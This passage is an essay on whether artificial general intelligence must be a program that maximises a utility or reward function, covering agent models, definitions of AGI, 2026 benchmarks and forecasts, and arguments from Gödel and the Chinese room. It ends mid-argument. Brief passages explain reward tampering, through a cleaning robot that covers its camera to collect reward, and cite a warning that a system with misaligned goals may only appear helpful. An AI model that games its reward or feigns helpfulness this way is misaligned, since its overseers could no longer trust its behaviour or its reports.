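# Must artificial general intelligence be a computer program that maximises a utility or reward function?

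## The claim, its three parts and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Researchers developed mathematical theories of AGI years before there were any candidate systems to test them on. Much of this theory models AGI as a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses the actions it predicts will maximise a number, called utility or reward.

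The picture contains three claims:

- AGI can be achieved at all.
- It would run on conventional hardware, meaning digital electronic computers, including the graphics processors on which current AI runs.
- It would have a utility or reward function and would maximise it.

One of these parts could be false while another is true. A machine made of unusual materials might reach AGI with no digital computer in it, and a program on an ordinary server might reach it without maximising anything.

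Theorists differ in how openly they state each part. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define AGI much as above and treat its possibility as disputed; the forecasts they collected ranged from a few years to never. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, assumes that human-level AI is possible, because his thesis (that high intelligence can go with almost any goal) would otherwise have no content. Theorists seldom state the hardware claim separately. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the project as making computers solve really difficult problems, which makes the computer part of the definition. Armstrong requires only an algorithm running on "some device". On the utility function, Everitt, Lea and Hutter call the rational agent framework "pervasive" in the study of AI and cite Weinbaum and Veitas as critics of it.

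### Why theorists assume it

To prove something about a machine that hasn't been built, a theorist needs a model of it. Everitt and colleagues point out that researchers can only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of a future AGI, and that even a full blueprint might leave its behaviour hard to predict. A utility function removes much of this uncertainty, because once the theorist specifies what the system maximises and what it believes, they can calculate its choice in every situation without knowing how it is built. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly speaks of defining the behaviour of future systems "before they are built". Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, similarly says that mathematical models already allow work on safety systems for an AGI agent, though it is unclear whether anyone could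 ever build one.

A result about self-modification illustrates the method. Suppose an agent can rewrite its own program, including its utility function, and judges every possible future by its current function. A later version with a different function would work towards different outcomes, which would generally score worse by the current one, so the agent leaves its function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues report a formal version of this argument, from 2016, that needs three conditions: the agent must evaluate the future with its current function, it must be able to predict how changing itself would alter its later behaviour, and the function must not itself favour the change. These conditions exclude systems that learn which actions bring reward without any model of their surroundings, and they exclude Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. A proof about "agents with a utility function"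 may therefore not apply to an actual machine that people describe that way.

Tractability is a good reason to study a model, but it isn't evidence that AGI will resemble the model. Some of the simplifications are plainly false of physical machines. For example, the framework usually separates the agent sharply from the world, with one channel for actions and another for observations, but a robot is part of the world it acts on, as Everitt and his co-authors concede.

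### Observation, action and the thing maximised

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. In Hibbard's version of the standard model, at each time step t the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment and receives an observation oₜ in return. The history, h, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The agent's policy, π, is the rule, learned or written, that turns what it has observed into an action. These definitions don't require a goal, since a policy might pick actions at random or copy what a human would do.

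To make the agent a maximiser, Hibbard adds a utility function u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and an environment model ρ, which gives the probability of each observation o after history h and action a. He also adds a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less, much as a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. Two equations then define value:

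v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The value of a history is its utility now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Each value depends on the other, so the calculation branches like a chess player's analysis, which goes from the best move to the possible replies and then to the best move again. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha), so u, ρ and γ together determine the policy, except when actions tie.

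Hibbard illustrates the averaging with a robot police officer that sees a gunman aim at a victim. He scores nine possible outcomes, from 0 if both people die to 1 if both go unhurt, and gives them made-up probabilities. The average score is 0.764 for shooting at the gunman and 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot shoots.

Strictly, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers and preferred gambles over outcomes have higher expected numbers. A representation theorem is a proof that any preferences that obey certain axioms can be described by a utility function. One such axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

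A reward function gives a number at each step of an agent's interaction. The return is the sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount factor γ, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Such a function can reward a robot for standing at the front door, but it cannot give extra reward for visiting the kitchen first unless the latest observation includes that fact. Reinforcement learning is training in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely.

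A loss function, which is distinct from a utility or reward function, computes the number that a training procedure reduces by adjusting a model's parameters. In pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Although training minimises the loss, the finished model does not necessarily minimise anything when people use it.

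### A clean room and a covered camera

A cleaning robot with a camera pointed at the floor could receive a reward of 1 at each step if the image shows no dirt and 0 if it shows some. Its owner cares whether the room is clean, so the owner's utility is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The reward and the utility agree as long as the robot gets its reward by cleaning. But if the robot drapes a cloth over the lens in a dirty room, the image shows no dirt, so the reward is 1 while the utility is 0.

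With a discount of 0.9, covering the lens with the cloth gives a reward of 1 at every step from the start, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If cleaning takes five unrewarded steps and the room then stays clean for good, the return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. A policy that maximised return would therefore cover the lens, though training might not produce such a policy, since the robot may never have tried the cloth. Everitt and colleagues list this kind of shortcut, corrupting the observations that the reward depends on, among the ways reinforcement learning can go wrong.

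The robot also has a utility function if we call its expected return its utility, as many writers do. Holtman defines utility as the discounted sum of rewards, and *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) uses "utility function" and "reward function" interchangeably. This definition is harmless unless a reader confuses the robot's utility with the owner's. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) guards against this confusion by treating the observed reward, which may be corrupt, only as evidence about a true utility function that the agent has to learn. Hibbard distinguishes reward from utility by its source. In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward as part of the problem the designer has to solve, whereas in the study of ethical AI, the utility function belongs to the agent as part of the designer's solution.

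### Three readings of "has a utility function"

The statement that a system has a utility function can mean any of the following:

- (a) Its behaviour fits a description on which it maximises some utility function.
- (b) Its makers trained it with a reward or designed it around a utility function.
- (c) It represents a utility function internally and acts on it.

Armstrong distinguishes a "descriptive" utility function, an abstract summary of an agent's preferences, from a "prescriptive" one that programmers put into the machine. The descriptive function is reading (a). The prescriptive function covers both (b) and (c), which is reasonable for a hand-written planner, where the function in the design is also the function in memory. In a trained system the two can differ, because engineers can choose the reward without knowing what the system will contain.

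A thermostat easily satisfies reading (a). If utility is defined to fall as the room drifts from the set temperature, the way the thermostat switches the heater looks roughly like maximisation. It even passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is that a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. Yet it was not trained with a reward, and it does not rank outcomes or compare futures. It only compares two temperatures and closes a switch. If an engineer had tuned the controller to minimise the temperature gap, reading (b) would also be true, even though the device would be the same.

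Chess programs differ in which of the three readings they satisfy. A traditional program satisfies all three: it looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches for material and placement, and plays towards the best score. Engineers could instead train a neural network with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so that the finished network turns each position straight into a move. This network satisfies reading (b) by construction. Whether it satisfies reading (c) is an open empirical question, because it may contain something that functions as a score, or only a vast stock of learned responses. A third program might learn by copying grandmasters' moves, with a loss for each wrong guess and no reward for winning, but anyone watching it play well would still say that it was trying to win.

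Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think a description of type (a) tells us little. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises this function predicts its decisions well. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for obtaining cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from the best possible pursuit of it. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their measure gives a score of zero to any system that cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the verdict still depends on how the modeller sets up the case, and they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. The example does not seem to support so strong a conclusion. If a mouse reaches real cheese from every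 corner of many mazes, the description is useful for predicting its behaviour, although it leaves open what mechanism produces that behaviour.

The numbers in such a description are not unique either, since doubling every utility and adding 5 leaves the preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes this point in terms borrowed from linguistics. It treats reward as syntax, a notation whose meaning lies in the preferences it expresses, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It is therefore pointless under reading (a) to ask which of the equivalent functions is the real one, but the question has an answer under reading (c), which requires a particular quantity to exist in the machine and affect what it does.

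Experiments can sometimes tell an internal goal from a habit. Abel and Ho describe the standard test, in which researchers train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat gives up the old route after very little retraining, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps to the old route, they suspect a habit. The same original training and reward could have produced either. Good performance is also weak evidence of an AI system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned internal objectives may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves those objectives.

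### Sufficient and necessary

Maximising a utility or reward function is sufficient for AGI if a system that did it well enough would be generally intelligent. It is necessary if nothing could be generally intelligent without it. Most of the mathematics supports claims of sufficiency. The best-known case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. Theorems about AIXI's abilities do not rule out other designs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls reinforcement learning "one proposal" for AGI, which allows for others.

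The objections mostly concern necessity. Eric Drexler, as cited by Everitt and colleagues, argues that AGI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal. AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, with no agent among its parts. Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern worry that the incentives to give such tools more general capabilities would be too strong to resist. They may well be right, but they are predicting what people will build, and Drexler could still be right about what AGI requires. Armstrong goes further and lists neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings as designs that are not based on a utility function. If he is right about human beings, general intelligence that does not satisfy reading (c) already exists.

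Human brains show that general intelligence does not need a digital computer. The unresolved dispute about hardware is over whether a digital computer is enough.

Whether an AGI must have a utility function also depends on the reading. Under (a), the claim may be true of nearly any competent system, in which case it would be of almost no use to an engineer. Under (b), a single AGI built without a reward or utility function would refute it. Refuting it under (c) would require looking inside an AGI and showing that nothing there functions as a utility function.

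## Whether artificial general intelligence can be achieved

The usual reason for believing that AGI is possible is that human beings exist. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and a single example is enough to prove that a thing is possible. The argument runs:

1. Human beings are generally intelligent.
2. Their intelligence comes from their brains, which are physical systems.
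3. If one physical process has produced something, another could in principle produce it too.
4. So people could in principle build a generally intelligent system.

Someone who thinks that the mind depends on a non-physical soul will deny the second step. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that intelligence requires a body. Chen (2026) sets this objection aside in *On the universal definition of intelligence* by considering AI systems that have sensors and motors. If Dreyfus is right, an AGI must be a robot, which is harder to build than a program but is still a physical system.

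The conclusion that AGI is possible leaves open how it would be built, what resources it would take and when it would arrive. Evolution made brains out of living cells, and a laboratory that grew a working brain from cells would achieve AGI without a computer program. Natural selection worked for hundreds of millions of years on enormous populations, and some theorists claim to have proved that learning a human-like mind from data would take an impossible amount of computation. Even if AGI is possible, it could arrive in 2028, in 2400 or never.

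Computation is at least getting cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year and that spending on computing grows 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10, or ten billion times over a decade. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall to a quarter or less each year. At a quarter each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

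If a known method could produce AGI but only at an extremely high price, this trend could make it affordable, but the trend doesn't show that any such method exists. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of computing power much easier to forecast than the abilities it will lead to, and they allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

### What would count as success

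Chen compares six definitions of intelligence and finds that none is widely accepted. Definitions of AGI differ as much, so a system could count as AGI under one definition but not another.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure adds up the reward an agent would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. It sets no threshold above which an agent counts as intelligent, and a system could score highly without knowing any language or resembling a person in any way. A very intelligent agent is by definition one that collects a lot of reward, but the definition does not specify whether the agent represents the reward internally.

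Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for storing long-term memories.

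Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and would have to relearn the circumstances of its work each time. They also concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. If such a system qualifies, a machine that answers questions but never acts on its own initiative could be an AGI, which would weaken the link between AGI and the pursuit of goals.

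The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much harder standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

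A machine that had all the mental abilities of one well-educated adult but cost a hundred times an adult's wage would count as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test on both skill and price. A machine that played thousands of simulated games superbly might score well on Legg and Hutter's scale but fail the other two tests because it couldn't read.

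The choice of definition also affects how much the existence of humans proves. If AGI means a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, the existence of such adults shows that it is possible. But no human outperforms nine tenths of professionals in every occupation, so no human is an example of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense. A large organisation of specialists plausibly comes close, and it too consists of physical parts. However, this extends the argument from one brain to many, and it gives no reason to expect that a machine could meet the definition's price limit.

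### The objection that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the first step of the argument. In December 2025 he said that general intelligence does not exist, because humans are highly specialised and fail to notice the problems they cannot solve.

The no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, gives this view some support. David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a machine is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Each opening pair can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "always guess 1", is right on exactly four of the eight possible strings. A rule can beat chance only if some strings are more likely than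 others.

LeCun added a counting argument about vision, treating the optic nerve as a million fibres, each on or off. There are then 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible signals into "yes" and "no". If a brain's wiring takes a few quadrillion bits to describe, there are at most 2 to the power of a few quadrillion possible wirings, which together can carry out only a vanishingly small share of these sortings.

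Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. In his view, brains are general because their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

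LeCun seems right about the vocabulary, and Hassabis assumes "enough time and memory", which no actual brain has. But the objection gives little reason to doubt that AGI is possible. The theorem gives patternless worlds the same weight as orderly ones, and almost all the sortings in LeCun's count are noise that nobody would want to recognise. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's scale, which gives simple environments more weight, or to the definitions based on human performance, which require a machine to match people at what people can do. If people are specialists, AGI has to match an unusually broad specialist, and the existence of people still shows that such breadth is possible. LeCun himself expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually.

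### Where systems stood in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. It places the system in interactive environments without instructions, so the system must explore to work out the goal and how to reach it. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard harness. This harness is the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions, and it is the same for every company's models. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%.

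The standard figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do when its surrounding software suits it. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every possible action.

Scores in mathematics rose just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The news outlet QbitAI put the best score at about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It scored much lower on other tests. AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses the command line.

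METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled humans on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, called the model's time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR could put that model's 50% horizon only at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure no longer distinguishes among the strongest models. A more basic problem, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

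METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still directed the work. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

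On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks and the proof had passed all the main ones, though the Clay Institute had not yet recognised it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

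If the proof holds, it refutes any claim that such systems cannot do first-rate mathematics. But it is evidence of depth in one field, and every definition of AGI also requires breadth. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI made no official declaration, as Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. AGI Society observes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

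ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the best evidence for the claim, cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. He pointed to ten tasks he had set out earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, ranging from following a new film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book. The two would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. In late November, Mowshowitz, who takes rapid progress very seriously, still described AI as "remarkably bad" at writing.

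On 22 November Elon Musk went further than Huang and announced that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is evidence against the claim that AI is superintelligent in every domain. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI has reached AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because they exclude physical skills. The speed at which a teenager learns is still relevant, because it is a mental ability.

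The claim looks premature by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, since a system that fails more than a quarter of a set of desktop tasks is unlikely to outperform strong professionals in every office job. Under the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, the answer would depend heavily on long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. Their scores date from 2025 and don't show whether Astra meets the definition.

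### Forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

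Other forecasters expect something comparable within a year or two. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to replace the researchers will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

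Part of this gap comes from differences in definition and timing. An AI that replaces AI researchers need not outperform lawyers and accountants, and the panel answered before Astra, METR's report and the Riemann proof. The panel's record on shorter-term questions also suggests that its dates are too late. In the spring, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos had nearly reached that before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier round gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it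 most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The short forecasts also have weaknesses. They rely on a report about one company that is missing most of its key evidence, and they extrapolate a recent acceleration beyond the available data. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that they now infer from METR's figures. The short forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though several heads of AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown.

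## Whether general intelligence can be computed

Human beings show that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but not that a computer program can be, because a program can only compute and a brain might do something else. The usual argument that programs can match brains starts from the Church-Turing thesis, a claim about what step-by-step procedures can achieve.

### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

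In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did long calculations by following fixed rules. Logicians call a procedure of this kind, such as long division, an effective method. It has a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and without any insight.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis, also named after the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Many logicians doubt that anyone can prove this, since "effective" is an informal notion, but the evidence is strong. Church, Turing and others defined the notion in very different ways, and all their definitions picked out the same set of functions. An ordinary digital computer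 can do whatever a Turing machine can, as long as it doesn't run out of memory.

There are also functions that no Turing machine can compute. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "loops". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

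The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by rote, so it implies nothing about brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists several well-known philosophers who overlooked this. The conclusion that a computer can simulate a brain requires a stronger claim, which the physicist David Deutsch put forward in 1985: a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. Many writers call this the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, though neither Church nor Turing proposed it.

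The physical version is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and it could be false. A machine that took one second over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running any program and checking after two seconds whether the program had stopped. Such a machine is logically possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open empirical question whether physics rules out every device that can compute more than a Turing machine.

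### The argument from simulation

Given the physical version, the argument that a program could be intelligent is short:

1. A physical process, mainly in the brain, produces human intelligence.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any physical process.
3. A good enough simulation of a brain would solve the problems that the brain can solve.
4. So some program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

The simulation does not have to be perfect. Brains are noisy, so if the simulation's errors are smaller than that noise, it should behave as the brain itself might have on another occasion.

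Even if one of the premises is false, AGI could still be a program. A program might reach general intelligence without simulating a brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. To show that no program could be an AGI, a critic has to find something an AGI must do that no program can do.

That is difficult, because any finite pattern of behaviour is computable. A person receives a finite amount of information in a lifetime and produces a finite number of responses. In principle, a program could look up the right response to every possible sequence of inputs in a table. The philosopher David Boyer argued similarly in 1983 that a machine could simulate the finite output of any human mind.

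But nobody could store a table with a row for each possible message. A message of 300 bits, about 37 characters of ordinary text, can take 2³⁰⁰ forms, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, however long it runs. The halting problem is uncomputable, and so is finding the best action under AIXI's rules. A problem is intractable if a program could solve it, but the time or memory it needs grows too fast to be practical as the cases get larger. A proof that intelligence is uncomputable would rule out an AGI program on any digital computer, while a proof that it is intractable would rule one out in practice, unless an approximation or a shortcut were good enough.

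### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that the mind is not a computer uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to take any formal system S that contains a moderate amount of arithmetic and construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

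Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce G.
3. A human who understands Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so the mind is not a machine at all.

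An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new system would have its own unprovable statement. Even a rule that added infinitely many such statements would leave another one unprovable.

The standard objection is to the claim that a human can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove this conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, the human must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the human's mathematical reasoning is S, then the human can't prove S's consistency either, so the human and the machine can both prove the conditional but not G. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before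 the paper appeared.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. An inconsistent system of ordinary logic can prove every statement, and people do not believe everything. But an inconsistency could be too well hidden for anyone to notice or use. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years. Lucas also pointed out that one can sometimes prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. Such a proof relies on further assumptions that might themselves be inconsistent, and it is hard to see how people could step outside all of their own reasoning.

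Two other objections don't depend on consistency. Paul Benacerraf argued that the mind might be a machine so complicated that no human could work out its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, yet nobody would conclude that Lucas's mind is of a different kind from theirs.

The physicist Roger Penrose revised the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that statement, although by assumption F′ includes all my reasoning. The contradiction is supposed to show that no formal system captures my reasoning.

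Penrose's version still requires people to know that they are sound. David Chalmers tried to show that this claim leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine. Penrose replied that mathematicians can separate their correctable errors from truths they find "unassailable", but the computer scientist Drew McDermott found this idea too vague to support his reply. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, also concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is non-mechanical. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable.

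Penrose accepts that the brain is physical, so he has to deny that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. He locates consciousness in quantum effects in microtubules, which are protein structures inside cells, and expects that explaining it will take new physics. Current quantum mechanics would not be enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system if it has enough time.

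Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only what Lucas claimed, that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A system doesn't need to recognise the Gödel statement of its own program to match people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and few people could recognise such a statement for any formal system. Gödel statements also haven't been much of an obstacle in ordinary mathematics. For example, Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a formal system with a Gödel statement of its own.

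### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle objects that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he does not know. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese.

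A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which Searle is only one part. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics think his head would then contain a second mind that he knew nothing about.

The scale of the task makes it hard to trust anyone's intuition about it. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each short piece of text it produces. At one operation a second, a person in the room would need more than 6,000 years to write one word.

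Even if Searle is right about understanding, his Chinese room argument doesn't limit how well a program can perform. He stipulates that the room gives excellent answers, so he accepts, at least for argument's sake, that a program can reproduce intelligent behaviour. In 1992 he went further and wrote that a digital computer can demonstrably simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for drawing this conclusion from a claim much stronger than Church's own thesis. If AGI is defined by the tasks it can do, a system could be AGI without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

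His argument bears more on whether a machine literally wants anything. If he is right, a chess program can use a score to choose its moves without understanding that the score has to do with winning. The program would still represent a utility function internally and act on it, because that requires only that it contain the score and use it to choose moves.

### Uses that nobody has listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their objection on biology. An affordance is something that an agent's surroundings offer it, such as a chance to eat or an obstacle in its path. They argue roughly as follows:

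1. The possible uses of an object depend on who is using it, for what purpose and with what other objects, so no finite list contains them all.
2. No rule allows anyone to deduce every new use from the old ones.
3. A program can work only within the set of possibilities that its designers defined in advance.
4. Organisms find and exploit new uses all the time.
5. So no program can have the general intelligence that organisms have.

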